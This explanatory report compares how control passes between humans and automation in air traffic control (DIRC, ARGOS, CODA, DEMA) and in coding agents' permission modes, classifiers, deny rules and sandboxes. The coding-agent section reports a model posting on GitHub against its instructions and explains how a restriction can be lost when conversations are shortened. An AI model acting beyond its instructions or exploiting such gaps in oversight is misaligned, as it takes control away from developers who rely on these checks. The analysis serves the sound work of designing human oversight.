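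The controller works with DIRC through a second screen beside the radar. *Empowering Human-AI Collaboration in Air Traffic Control through Smart Interaction Design* (Tyburzy, Jameel and colleagues, 2024) describes a display that lists DIRC's flights and the instructions it has given them. The controller can use the display to take over a flight, and DIRC can use it to request approval or hand a flight back. *User Centered Interface Design for Human Autonomy Teaming in Air Traffic Control* (Tyburzy, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that German and Austrian controllers who tried a later version found it easier to use.

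The task module is therefore a whole flight. The designs have no switch for handing over one function across the sector, such as leaving every altitude change to DIRC while the controller resolves every conflict. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) describes the human and machine as dynamically coordinating who does which tasks. On the screen, they do this mainly by passing flights back and forth.

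A controller typically has 10 to 15 aircraft in a sector. With 12, each under either human or machine control, there are 4,096 possible configurations. Every switch does the same thing and the radar symbols show each setting, which makes the configurations easier to keep track of. But the aircraft can be treated independently only while they stay well apart. Twelve flights form 66 pairs, and any pair can come into conflict. If DIRC controls one aircraft and the human controls the other, each might wait for the other to act, or both might turn their aircraft the same way. The pairs that interact also change from minute to minute as the traffic moves.

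Dividing the airspace by height would be simpler. In a prototype that Böhm and colleagues tested, DIRC guided every aircraft above flight level 365, or about 36,500 feet. Participants liked the clear boundary but thought it complicated emergencies, when the controller has to act quickly. For example, an aircraft that loses cabin pressure above the boundary has to descend through it. The design also let the controller assign work to DIRC by area, time or aircraft.

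### One flight and its return

Suppose an airliner enters the sector in level flight and the controller assigns it to DIRC. A triangle on the radar screen shows that DIRC has control, while a square would mean the human does. The second screen lists each instruction with the time DIRC sent it. If the airliner has to leave the sector at a different height, DIRC sends the new height to the cockpit. If nothing unusual happens, DIRC then transfers the flight to the next sector, and the controller never speaks to the pilot.

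This time, another of DIRC's flights is on a crossing path, and DIRC cannot find a way to keep the two aircraft 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. Diedrich's *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung* (January 2026) compared several ways for DIRC to hand flights back. In one of them, both aircraft symbols turn orange and a 40-second countdown appears. The controller can point at the warning to see which other aircraft is involved, and click to take over a flight early. Otherwise, both flights return to the controller automatically when the countdown ends, at the same time as an existing alarm, the short-term conflict alert, goes off.

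That alarm detects conflicts only one to two minutes ahead, according to Finck. A controller who waits for the countdown to end has that long to understand the situation, choose a solution, instruct a pilot and see the aircraft respond. Two aircraft heading toward each other, each flying at 450 knots, get 15 nautical miles closer every minute. Participants in Diedrich's study said data-link messages can take up to 90 seconds, so the controller would have to use the radio.

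During the countdown, the controller can take the flight back early but cannot refuse it, because DIRC has no solution and someone else has to find one. Diedrich also assumed that DIRC should give up a flight when the aircraft's own collision-avoidance system activates or the pilot signals an emergency. The controller would therefore get flights back when they are hardest to handle, and those are the flights the out-of-the-loop problem would affect.

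### Comparing ways to hand back control

Diedrich showed animated mock-ups to seven air traffic researchers and one working controller, who ranked the designs and rated each on several scales. Not everyone assessed every situation. The last column of the table gives the average rating, from −3 to 3, for how supportive, simple, efficient and clear each design was.

| Situation | Design | Ranked first by | Practical rating |
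|---|---|---|---|
| DIRC cannot resolve a conflict | DIRC returns both flights after a five-second warning | 2 of 8 | 1.00 |
| DIRC cannot resolve a conflict | DIRC returns them after a 40-second countdown | 2 of 8 | 0.50 |
| DIRC cannot resolve a conflict | DIRC proposes a solution for approval and keeps the flights | 4 of 8 | 0.13 |
| DIRC's height control fails | DIRC returns the flights, ranked by risk of conflict | 4 of 7 | 0.31 |
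| DIRC's height control fails | The human controls height and DIRC controls direction | 1 of 7 | −0.75 |
| DIRC's height control fails | The human takes the flights and DIRC only suggests routes | 2 of 7 | −0.19 |
| A pilot requests a new height | The controller takes the flight and answers by radio | 1 of 6 | 1.54 |
| A pilot requests a new height | The controller approves or rejects the request and DIRC replies | 5 of 6 | 2.04 |

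For conflicts, half of the participants ranked the proposed solution first, but it had the lowest rating for practicality of the three designs. It scored much higher for being interesting and new, which may have influenced the ranking. Three participants pointed out that it would need a faster data link than controllers have today.

Participants agreed more about sharing control of a single aircraft. When DIRC's height control failed, they gave the lowest rating to the design in which the human took over height and DIRC kept steering. Some could not tell which tasks were theirs, although others thought sharing could reduce workload if the division were clear. Height and direction work poorly as separate modules because a controller can resolve the same conflict by changing either one. A human who wants to climb an aircraft over another needs to know whether DIRC is about to turn that aircraft.

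Three participants also doubted whether they could trust the rest of DIRC once part of it had failed. This resembles Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spreads between functions of the same component. The participants worried about having to take over many flights one click at a time. Returning all the flights at once would be quicker and make it harder to overlook one, but it would give the controller the whole workload immediately.

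Half of the participants approved of a countdown before a handback, but some warned that controllers might mistake it for the time left until the conflict. The design also left unclear whether DIRC would keep instructing the aircraft during the 40-second countdown. If it did, the controller and DIRC could give the same pilot different instructions, and if it did not, the aircraft might briefly have no one guiding it.

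Six of the eight participants wanted the human controller to confirm each handback, so that it could not go unnoticed. But DIRC must return the flight even without confirmation, because it has already reached its limit. One participant objected to having to click to confirm something the controller could not refuse.

Diedrich recommended returning both aircraft in a conflict together, using a countdown, and not sharing control of a single aircraft. The first recommendation makes sense because a controller who receives only one of the aircraft still depends on DIRC for the other. The evidence for the other two is weaker. The mock-ups showed only a small part of the radar picture, several features changed from one design to the next, and nobody had to take over any traffic. The results therefore show which designs a few experts preferred, but they don't show which would help a controller recover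 fastest.

Böhm and colleagues came closer to measuring awareness. Four controllers and six air traffic experts looked at a still picture of the traffic, dealt with a request from DIRC, and then looked back to find what had changed. They found 67% of the changes with a design based on a list of flights and 63% with one based on a second radar picture. They found almost all the changes after a conflict, but only about half after a request to redirect an aircraft.

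An exchange with DIRC took about 19 seconds, so even a short interruption may be long enough for the controller to lose track of something. But the test did not include a group that watched the picture without interruption, and such a group might have missed some changes too. Böhm and colleagues also thought some kinds of change were easier to see than others, which would explain the differences between situations.

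### Three figures for the benefit

DLR researchers have published three figures for how much traffic or work the new arrangement could handle. The 80% figure comes from a trial without DIRC, the 35% figure is an assumption, and the 125% figure comes from simulations with DIRC that DLR has described only briefly.

Hunger, Böhm and colleagues (2025), in *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*, reported the earlier trial, held in autumn 2023. Seven controllers from Germany and Austria worked in a simulated sector over north-west Germany. They handled the traffic in the usual teams of two and then alone, at 40% and 80% of the sector's declared capacity, the maximum traffic it may accept. The controllers did not know the sector, so the researchers chose 80% on the assumption that it would feel like 100% in a familiar one.

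A controller working alone had six support tools, which highlighted aircraft that needed attention, accepted conflict-free requests from neighbouring sectors, and proposed new routes. None of them controlled flights, as DIRC does. Engel and colleagues nevertheless credit DIRC with the result. According to Böhm and colleagues, having so many new tools increased the controllers' workload, and DLR introduced the digital controller in response.

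Hunger and colleagues found no negative effect on safety, workload, situation awareness or efficiency at 80%. They measured awareness partly by how often aircraft left the sector at the wrong height. With only seven participants, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also assumed that every aircraft had a data link and that pilots answered data link messages about as quickly as they would by voice. The job would be much harder with messages that take 90 seconds.

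The experimenters scripted failed data links, ill passengers, pilot requests for different altitudes, and aircraft that climbed or descended at the wrong rate. They did not script a failure of the support tools, so the trial has the same limitation as the nuclear experiment with the broken valve, in which the aid kept working while something else went wrong.

In their cost study, Engel and colleagues assume that DIRC would take over 35% of a controller's workload. They call this figure conservative, but they did not measure it. They use it to estimate that European air traffic organisations could save up to €560 million a year, which is 35% of the €1.6 billion those organisations spend on employing controllers for this kind of airspace.

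That calculation treats 35% less work as 35% fewer controllers. If DIRC took over 35% of a two-person team's work, the rest would still occupy 1.3 people. One controller could not handle the rest at full traffic, and Engel and colleagues acknowledge that sectors would have to be smaller or less busy. They also expect airlines to save €360 million through fewer delays, although 35% of the €900 million in delay costs they attribute to controller shortages is €315 million.

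DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* reports that European controllers working with DIRC handled up to 125% of a sector's declared capacity "safely and efficiently" in exercises. In June 2026, DLR reported that human and digital controllers had together managed up to 25% more than the current maximum. Neither announcement gives the number of participants, the scenarios, the effect on awareness or what happened if DIRC failed. They support the claim that the arrangement can work in heavy traffic, but not that it is safe if DIRC fails.

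High capacity makes that missing test more important. Engel and colleagues give the example of a sector with a capacity of 60 flights an hour. At 125% of capacity, it would handle 75 flights an hour. At the level of the 2023 trial, one person with the earlier support tools would have handled 48. If DIRC stopped working, a single controller could have 27 more flights arriving each hour than at the trial's level. Supervisors could delay new arrivals and send a colleague to help, but the aircraft already in the sector would need instructions in the meantime.

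### ARGOS and the division by complexity

Eurocontrol, which manages air traffic for a group of European countries, is developing a different arrangement at its Maastricht centre. Its ATC Real Ground-breaking Operational System (ARGOS) separates basic traffic from complex traffic. Diedrich describes three modes:

- In the support mode, ARGOS shows conflicts and suggests solutions, and the controller decides.
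- In the hybrid mode, it can also deal with simple data-link traffic after the controller agrees.
- In the automatic mode, it controls the aircraft without supervision. Eurocontrol intends this mode for sectors with little traffic, for instance at night, and only where every aircraft has a working data link.

Three modes are easier to remember than a separate setting for each flight. In the automatic mode, ARGOS also controls every flight, so there are no conflicts between human-controlled and machine-controlled flights. But the arrangement depends on ARGOS detecting when traffic stops being basic. A thunderstorm could make a quiet sector complex within minutes, and the controller would then take over a sector that nobody had been watching.

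To allow time for a handback, Eurocontrol intends ARGOS to choose solutions that stay safe for a certain period if something unexpected happens, such as a lost data link or a pilot who does not carry out an instruction within two minutes. The controller can use that period to work out what is happening. In the DIRC countdown, by contrast, the machine returns two aircraft that are already heading for a conflict. DIRC could also hand back a flight while a safe path still exists, but it would then return more flights that it could have handled itself.

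ARGOS's approach is not yet proven in routine use. In January 2026, Diedrich still described ARGOS as a research project and automatic control as a goal of its developers.

### Cooperation, collaboration and human oversight

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses its own scale for AI in aviation in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Level 1 covers systems that assist a person, level 2 covers teams of people and machines, and level 3 covers machines that decide and act by themselves, whether or not a human can override them. ARGOS's automatic mode would probably be level 3.

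EASA divides level 2 into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the machine follows a division of tasks fixed in advance and reports its actions to the person. In collaboration, the person and the machine share an understanding of the situation and can change the division in real time. A DIRC that always controlled the aircraft above flight level 365 would be cooperating, while one that exchanged flights with the controller as the traffic changed would be closer to collaborating.

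Collaboration requires more testing than cooperation. For cooperation, a tester can concentrate on one division of the work and the ways it can fail. Testing collaboration also means covering changes from one division to another, including changes that begin while an aircraft is still carrying out an earlier instruction. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, an early step towards binding requirements, in November 2025 and invited comments until February 2026.

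The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, also affects air traffic control indirectly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 14 does not apply directly to air traffic control systems, but Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules for AI that performs a safety function.

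DIRC's interface meets part of that standard, because the controller can take back any flight. Stopping the whole system is harder, since the aircraft keep flying and somebody has to guide them. Regulators who want effective oversight would therefore have to work out how many flights one controller can take back at once, and limit traffic accordingly.

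## An air traffic assistant that takes over single routine tasks

CODA, the COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant, is meant to take over single routine tasks, such as managing a change to an aircraft's transponder code, which identifies the aircraft on radar. The human controller would keep the flight and remain solely responsible for keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. The controller would therefore have less to take back if CODA failed than if DIRC did, since a DIRC failure may return several whole flights at once.

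SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, funded the project. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant's rules, its interface and what controllers thought of both. It presents CODA as an early design, not yet a mature example of what EASA calls collaboration.

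### Which tasks CODA may take

Controllers deal with many routine events, such as first radar contact with a flight, standard arrival routes and transfers between sectors. CODA may take on a task only if it meets all five of these conditions:

- The task does not directly create, change or replace an instruction that keeps aircraft apart or is otherwise critical to safety.
- It has no direct and immediate effect on the minimum distances between aircraft.
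- Its duration and consequences are limited.
- The controller can see it, interrupt it, reverse it and recover from it.
- Nothing in the traffic, the radio exchanges or the coordination with other sectors makes delegation ambiguous.

Whether a task is eligible therefore depends on the situation as well as the type of task. CODA may help with a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but a speed change that keeps two aircraft apart stays with the controller. CODA may suggest a conflict-free direct route to shorten a flight, but it may not suggest a direct route to resolve a conflict.

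The two speed changes may differ only in the reason behind them, which the software may not know. Veyrié and colleagues give examples of plans that CODA could miss. A controller may be delaying an instruction to keep options open for the order of arrivals, waiting for a pilot to read something back, or expecting two aircraft to interact although no system has registered a conflict yet. When CODA misses such a plan, the controller has to reject the task or take it back, so enforcing the fifth condition is partly the controller's job.

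A speed change can also start as one kind and become the other. An aircraft that slows by 20 knots will be about 3.3 nautical miles further back after ten minutes than it would have been. That is two-thirds of the normal 5-mile separation between aircraft at the same height.

Veyrié and colleagues leave conflict detection to the controller because it is closely tied to monitoring separation and choosing a solution. CODA can use a conflict alert only as a sign of complex traffic or a reason not to take a task. It may not take over tasks for any flight in a known or suspected conflict, so the controller keeps those tasks while dealing with the conflict, but CODA can still take over tasks for other flights.

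### Three modes

CODA has three modes, which differ in who starts a transfer of work and what happens if the controller does not respond.

| Mode | What CODA does | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | The task stays with the controller |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a task and waits for approval | The task stays with the controller |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking over a task and allows a veto | CODA takes the task |

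In Manual mode, CODA might remind the controller about a change of transponder code. In Proactive-Light, roughly level 5 on the ten-level scale, it might prepare the change for approval. In Proactive-Strong, roughly level 6, it could take over managing the task unless the controller objected. In the prototype, this means the task moves to CODA's side of the screen, but CODA gains no authority to give pilots unrestricted instructions.

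Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes as a compromise. More modes would have allowed finer adjustments, but they would have been easier to confuse and would have made it harder to form a stable idea of how the assistant behaves. A single on/off switch could not distinguish between recommending a task and starting one.

The mode determines how tasks are transferred between the controller and CODA, but not who has each task. In Manual mode the controller can still give CODA a task, and in Proactive-Strong the controller can keep one. The screen shows who has each task, but the controller also needs to know the mode to predict what will happen to the next task.

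CODA combines adaptive and adaptable automation. The software can switch modes as conditions change, and the controller can approve or refuse a transfer, take back a task, or return to Manual.

### How CODA changes mode

The switching rule uses ratings of the complexity of the traffic, the load of routine tasks and the controller's mental state. Other parts of the project estimate mental state from signals such as brain activity, heart activity and eye movements. A high mental state rating means that the controller may be tired or strained and need more help.

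Each rating is low (1), medium (2) or high (3), and CODA makes one for the present and one for the near future. It combines them into a score:

*score = present weight × present rating + forecast weight × predicted rating*

The weights add up to 1. CODA compares the highest of the three scores with thresholds for changing mode. The threshold for moving up to a mode is higher than the one for moving back down, and the score must stay past a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes. These safeguards keep CODA from switching back and forth when a score hovers around one value.

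This example uses illustrative numbers. CODA weights the present at 0.6 and the forecast at 0.4. It enters Proactive-Light at 2.0 and leaves it for Manual at 1.6. It enters Proactive-Strong at 2.6 and leaves it for Proactive-Light at 2.2. It waits 30 seconds before moving up and 60 seconds before moving down. Traffic has the highest score throughout, and CODA has a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state.

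| Traffic now | Traffic predicted | Score | Mode after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Medium | 1.4 | Manual |
| Medium | High | 2.4 | Proactive-Light |
| High | High | 3.0 | Proactive-Strong |
| Medium | High | 2.4 | Proactive-Strong |
| Medium | Medium | 2.0 | Proactive-Light |
| Low | Medium | 1.4 | Manual |

In the second row, for instance, the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, which is above 2.0, so CODA starts recommending tasks after 30 seconds. The same score occurs two rows later, but CODA stays in Proactive-Strong because 2.4 is still above the threshold for leaving that mode. The gap between thresholds makes the modes more stable, but a controller cannot work out the mode from the traffic alone as a result.

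CODA may enter Proactive-Strong only if its estimate of the controller's mental state is reliable enough. Otherwise, it ignores the estimate and goes no further than Proactive-Light. If the estimate becomes unreliable while CODA is in Proactive-Strong, it moves down even if traffic is still heavy. This limits CODA's authority, but a loose sensor at the busiest moment could leave the controller having to approve every transfer that CODA would otherwise have started.

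The rule is unclear about whether CODA can stay in Proactive-Light without a reliable estimate. Veyrié and colleagues say it may, depending on the chosen safety policy, but their list of transitions sends it to Manual when the estimate becomes unreliable.

A larger mismatch concerns what the estimate has to show. Because the formula counts only the highest score, Proactive-Strong would require either heavy traffic and a reliable reading that the controller is alert, or light traffic and a reliable reading of severe strain. Elsewhere, Veyrié and colleagues describe strain as a reason to increase automation only when traffic or task load is also high. If the software followed the formula and the training followed the description, controllers would sometimes predict the wrong mode, as the pilots of flight 214 did.

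### Reducing 729 states to a few rules

Each of the three ratings has a present and a predicted value, and each value has three possible levels, which gives 3⁶, or 729, possible input states. No controller could learn a separate response to each. Veyrié and colleagues therefore also built a decision tree, a series of simple questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a decision to increase automation, decrease it or leave it unchanged.

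The tree is limited to a depth of about four questions. Each question has two possible answers, so four questions lead to at most 16 endings, and each ending covers an average of at least 45 of the 729 states. A designer can read every path and look for unsafe ones. A path can also serve as an explanation, for example that automation is increasing because traffic is heavy or soon will be.

However, the prototype's switching rule uses the thresholds, while the tree is mainly for reviewing the policy. The two could give different results for some states, and Veyrié and colleagues do not report how often this happens. If CODA switched modes by one method and took its explanations from the other, it could give a controller the wrong reason for a change. A computer could easily compare the two methods in all 2,187 cases (729 states in each of the three modes) before also checking the waiting times.

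The project also collected 215 judgements through questionnaires about what CODA should do in particular states. The respondents included expert controllers, students and the project's own partners. Veyrié and colleagues used the answers to inspect and tune the rules, not as evidence that controllers would accept the system in practice.

### Showing who has each task

The final interface has one column for the controller and one for CODA. Each flight has a card listing its tasks, and the card or a single task moves to the other column when responsibility for it changes. A vertical timeline shows when the work is due, with lines marking the deadlines for reviewing a task or carrying it out. The controller can transfer several tasks together if they belong to the same flight or are of the same type.

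An earlier version had a third column for unassigned tasks. Controllers questioned the need for it and suggested placing these tasks between the other two columns, which is closer to how they arrange the paper or electronic strips that represent flights.

A small triangle shows whether traffic, task load or the controller's mental state is driving the level of automation, now and in the forecast. When CODA proposes or starts a transfer, a short message explains what is changing and why, and the controller can open a panel for more detail. In the workshops, controllers preferred this to a constant stream of explanations, which would have given them something else to monitor.

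The prototype runs on its own screen, so a controller has to look away from the radar to see who has a task. Controllers asked for the main information to appear on the radar display, with a symbol beside anything CODA had changed. Veyrié and colleagues agree that the information should be close to the traffic, but warn that mixing it too closely with other information could hide which system produced it and make the display harder to certify. The separate screen was a compromise for research, not their recommendation for a working control room.

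### What controllers would accept

Veyrié and colleagues held three workshops in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024. Thirteen people from outside the research team took part: eight expert controllers, three student controllers and two engineering students. The experts were all instructors with more than 15 years of experience. In the first workshop, the researchers asked about routine work and its difficulties before discussing what to automate. They also asked which tasks should always stay with a person.

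By the last workshop, participants had a working prototype to criticise. They called its five-second veto window "much too short" and thought 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take back a task at any time until CODA had started carrying it out, and Veyrié and colleagues made this a design requirement. Once CODA has started, the controller can still take over, but has to correct any mistake through normal procedures.

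Even 15 seconds may be too short when a controller is busy. In the German tests of DIRC, one exchange with the machine took about 19 seconds, so a 15-second veto window could open and close during an exchange without the controller noticing. CODA uses Proactive-Strong when demand is high, which makes a missed window more likely. Being able to take back a task until work starts helps most when CODA announces the task long before starting it. For a task that CODA could start immediately, a designer would still have to set a minimum delay.

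Controllers wanted about five minutes' notice of a mode change, because a change could affect how they planned the traffic. They found three minutes uncomfortable. They suggested colouring the timeline to show which mode CODA would be in, but this preview would rely on predictions that may change. If the timeline shows Proactive-Strong starting at 10:05 and the expected traffic does not arrive, CODA must either change mode unnecessarily or cancel the change after the controller has planned for it. Veyrié and colleagues recommend limiting how often CODA switches, but do not say what it should do in this case.

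The controllers also worried about losing skills and recommended moderate use. Routine tasks may help controllers stay aware of traffic as well as keep their skills, so even a task with no direct effect on separation may help them maintain it. For example, handling a flight's first radar contact gives a controller a reason to notice the aircraft. The controller could lose that cue if CODA handled the contact, much as paper-mill operators lost the sounds and smells of the plant.

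The comments on veto windows and previews came from two controllers, the only ones of the eight experts who attended the last workshop. The comments are useful for finding faults in a design, but not for setting an exact number of seconds. The workshops tested only whether controllers found the design acceptable, not whether it reduced workload, improved awareness or helped them handle traffic.

### A trial with whole flights

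The project tested performance separately in March 2025, when four controllers worked with CODA for a week in a realistic simulation in Madrid, with people playing the pilots over a voice link. Bonelli (2025) reports in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* that technical constraints led the project to focus on dividing flights between the controller and the AI. The trial therefore resembled DIRC's division of work more than the single-task delegation that Veyrié and colleagues describe.

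The prototype had two levels of autonomy. At the low level, CODA proposed which flights the AI would manage, and controllers had to approve the proposals. At the high level, CODA assigned flights automatically, and controllers could take them back. A yellow circle marked each flight under AI control. The scenarios included a gradual rise in traffic, a gradual fall and two sudden peaks.

| Measure | Result in the trial |
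|---|---|
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Improved |
| Stress and fatigue | Fell |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Safety in normal conditions | Maintained |
| Conflicts during peak traffic | Fell measurably |
| Operational efficiency | Improved slightly |
| Number of flights handled | No measurable change |
| Cost efficiency | No measurable improvement |

Bonelli attributes the unchanged workload to the time it took to learn the system and the need to monitor the flights under AI control. The trial's results can't show which was the main cause. Workload should fall with practice if it was learning, but may not if it was monitoring. In July 2025, the CODA project nevertheless announced improvements in workload, stress and fatigue. That announcement covered a concept workshop and an earlier small simulation as well as the trial, which may explain the difference.

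The fall in conflicts is the most encouraging result because it concerns the traffic itself, but four controllers are too few to show how reliable it is. Bonelli says the project measured situation awareness by questionnaire, so the improvement in awareness may partly reflect how aware the controllers felt. He also expects CODA to increase capacity, though the trial found no increase.

The project measured the controllers' mental states more successfully than it predicted them. Bonelli reports that brain recordings gave reliable readings of all the states in real time. Forecasts of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but forecasts of stress and vigilance were less accurate and varied too little. This is a problem for the five-minute preview, because CODA's switching rule uses a forecast of mental state.

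All three scenarios varied the amount of traffic. None was designed to test how well controllers recover when the assistant fails, or whether recovery is easier after delegating single tasks than after delegating whole flights. To find out, researchers would need to compare the two kinds of delegation in the same traffic and make the assistant fail in both.

### Delegating single tasks in Sweden

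Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, asked a small group of Swedish air traffic experts about a similar assistant, called DEMA. They began with two tasks, one in which DEMA coordinated a route near the border with another sector and one in which it managed a flight and resolved its conflicts with three others. Two controllers tried both in a simulator before the group discussed them.

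The group thought border coordination was workable but had serious doubts about conflict resolution. Resolving one flight's conflicts is less self-contained than it looks, because the outcome depends on every aircraft nearby. The pilot of any of those aircraft could ask for a new route at any time and upset DEMA's plan, and the controllers did not know how DEMA would respond. They also feared losing skills if DEMA handled most conflicts and returned only the difficult ones.

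The controllers and researchers then designed a third use together. In their example, an aircraft flying from Norway to Poland cannot yet take a direct route because of a restricted area. The route may not be clear for up to 30 minutes, so the controller tells DEMA to monitor it and continues with other work. When the route is clear of the restricted area, DEMA notifies the controller and opens a tool for checking conflicts. The controller needs about ten seconds to check the route before approving it.

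CODA's rules would also allow help with a direct route that shortens a flight, but only if the route is free of conflicts. The Swedish design assigns this check to the controller. The design saves the controller up to half an hour of repeated checking but still leaves the decision that affects separation to them.

In the two original tasks, DEMA's messages had a timer, and DEMA took a default action if the controller did not respond in time. The choice of default matters as much as the length of the timer.

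The controllers trusted DEMA to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that they trusted the existing tools DEMA was using rather than the assistant as a whole. The controllers may also have been more cautious about safety than about shortening a route. If trust depends on the tools, designers could introduce an assistant one task at a time, starting with tasks that use tools controllers already trust.

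## Coding agents: choosing which actions need approval

A coding agent is an AI system that uses tools to work on software. When asked to fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, changes some of them, runs the tests and uses the results to choose its next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. Both let the operator, here the developer, decide which actions the agent may take without approval.

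CODA could take over a task only if the controller could see, interrupt and reverse it. A similar test distinguishes a coding agent's four main kinds of action. Reading a file changes nothing, though it may expose a password. Developers can usually undo an edit, because version control keeps earlier copies of files. Commands are harder to judge, since one may list the contents of a folder and another may delete it. An agent using the network can send code or data to other people, and nobody can reliably undo that.

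These differences make the four actions natural task modules, but they overlap. Running a project's tests may involve reading files, writing a report and contacting a server, so a developer who allows commands partly allows the other three actions too. Both products therefore offer a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit the files and network addresses a command can reach.

### Permission modes and rules in Claude Code

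A permission mode determines which actions Claude Code takes without asking. The table condenses the six modes described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | The developer approves or rejects each one |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and simple file commands in the project folder | The developer approves or rejects each one |
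| Plan | Reading, and commands that pass an automatic check | Edits wait until the developer approves a plan |
| Auto | Almost everything that passes an automatic check | The check blocks them |
| Don't ask | Reading, and whatever the developer has approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no check | A few still need approval |

In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the developer. Most reads and edits in the project folder skip this review. By default, the classifier blocks many actions, including mass-deleting cloud data, releasing software to customers, and merging a change that no person has approved. According to Anthropic, most interactive sessions now start in auto mode. Until August 2026, they started in Manual mode. Anthropic recommends the bypass mode only on isolated machines where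 the agent can do no damage.

Developers can add rules for single tools or commands. An allow rule lets an action run, an ask rule requires approval, and a deny rule blocks the action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If a developer denies all commands for a cloud service but allows one that only lists files, Claude Code still blocks the listing. The fixed order makes the outcome easy to predict, but developers can't make exceptions to a deny rule.

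A rule's effect can also depend on the mode. When a developer enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to let any program run, and restores them when the developer leaves that mode. In bypass mode, deny rules still apply but allow rules have no effect.

Pressing Shift+Tab moves from one mode to the next, and a status bar shows the current one. But if a plan is waiting for approval, pressing the same keys approves it. A developer who wants to leave plan mode could therefore start the agent on a plan they meant to reject.

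### Two separate settings in Codex

Codex has one setting for what the agent can access and another for when it must ask for approval. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists three sandbox modes: the agent can only read, can also write in the project folder, or has full access. It also lists three common approval policies, under which Codex asks before any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never asks. These modes and policies combine into nine configurations.

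Because access and approval are separate settings, an operator can have the agent ask fewer questions without giving it more power. An agent that can only read and never asks is suitable for an unattended automatic job. The same approval policy with full access removes every check. The recommended Codex setup for a project under version control is the middle setting of each. The agent can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but it has no network access and must ask before going beyond these limits.

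Developers using Codex can send its approval requests to a reviewer agent instead of answering them themselves. According to OpenAI, the reviewer does not examine routine actions that the sandbox already allows. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier examines most commands, including those that affect only the project folder. Codex therefore relies more than auto mode on limiting the damage a bad command can do, and less on recognising the command. Claude Code users can also limit the damage by turning on its sandbox.

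### One bug fix under three configurations

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice for delivery. A developer asks an agent to fix the bug and open a pull request, which lets colleagues review the change before it becomes part of the main code. The agent has to commit the change (record it in the project's history) and then push it (upload it to the shared copy of the project).

| Step | Claude Code, Manual | Claude Code, auto | Codex, recommended settings |
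|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit a file | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Run the tests | Asks | Runs after a check | Runs without network access |
| Commit the change | Asks | Runs after a check | Asks, because the sandbox protects the project's history |
| Push it | Asks | Runs after a check | Asks, because this needs the network |
| Open the pull request | Asks | Runs after a check | Asks, because this needs the network |

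If the agent needs three attempts at the edit and tests, Manual mode produces nine prompts, Codex produces three and auto mode produces none. The first seven prompts in Manual mode concern work on the developer's own computer, most of it easy to undo. The last two concern actions that affect other people, and they appear after the developer has clicked "yes" seven times.

The developer can reduce the prompts by telling Claude Code not to ask again about the test command. Claude Code saves that answer for later sessions on the same project, but approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Each of these answers changes the configuration, and a developer who returns a month later may not remember which actions they approved.

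In auto mode, the main human check moves to the pull request. The agent can push to any ordinary branch of the project, including the main branch, unless the remote repository protects that branch. A developer who wants an earlier check can add "ask" rules, which require approval before the agent pushes or opens a pull request. The developer then gets two prompts during the job, both at points where the change leaves their computer.

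In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. By then, the developer may not have been following the work. For the most dangerous deletions, such as removing the user's home folder, the terminal shows a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers. In CODA's veto window, by contrast, the machine proceeds if nobody objects.

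### Limits and instructions

The developer could also tell the agent not to push, and the model would usually follow that instruction. A deny rule does not depend on the model following it, because Claude Code checks each command against the rule before running it. Anthropic explains that written instructions influence what the model attempts but do not change what the software allows. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had posted publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, against its instructions.

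An instruction such as "don't push" has more force in auto mode, because the classifier treats it as a reason to block a push. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation before each check. Claude Code shortens long conversations, and if it removes the message containing the instruction, the restriction can be lost. The status bar would still show auto mode, so the developer might have no sign that the restriction was gone. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

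Rules for commands match only the text of a command, so they can miss some of what a program does when it runs. For firm restrictions on files and network access, Anthropic recommends the sandbox, because the operating system enforces those restrictions however the command is written.

Limits also differ in who can change them. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that they cannot override an administrator's deny rules but can widen some of the sandbox's limits on reading files. A deny rule may therefore be the stronger barrier against a user who wants fewer restrictions, even though the sandbox may be better at containing an agent's mistakes.

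### How developers' approval habits change

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use these controls. It covered millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the interface other companies use to access Anthropic's models, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

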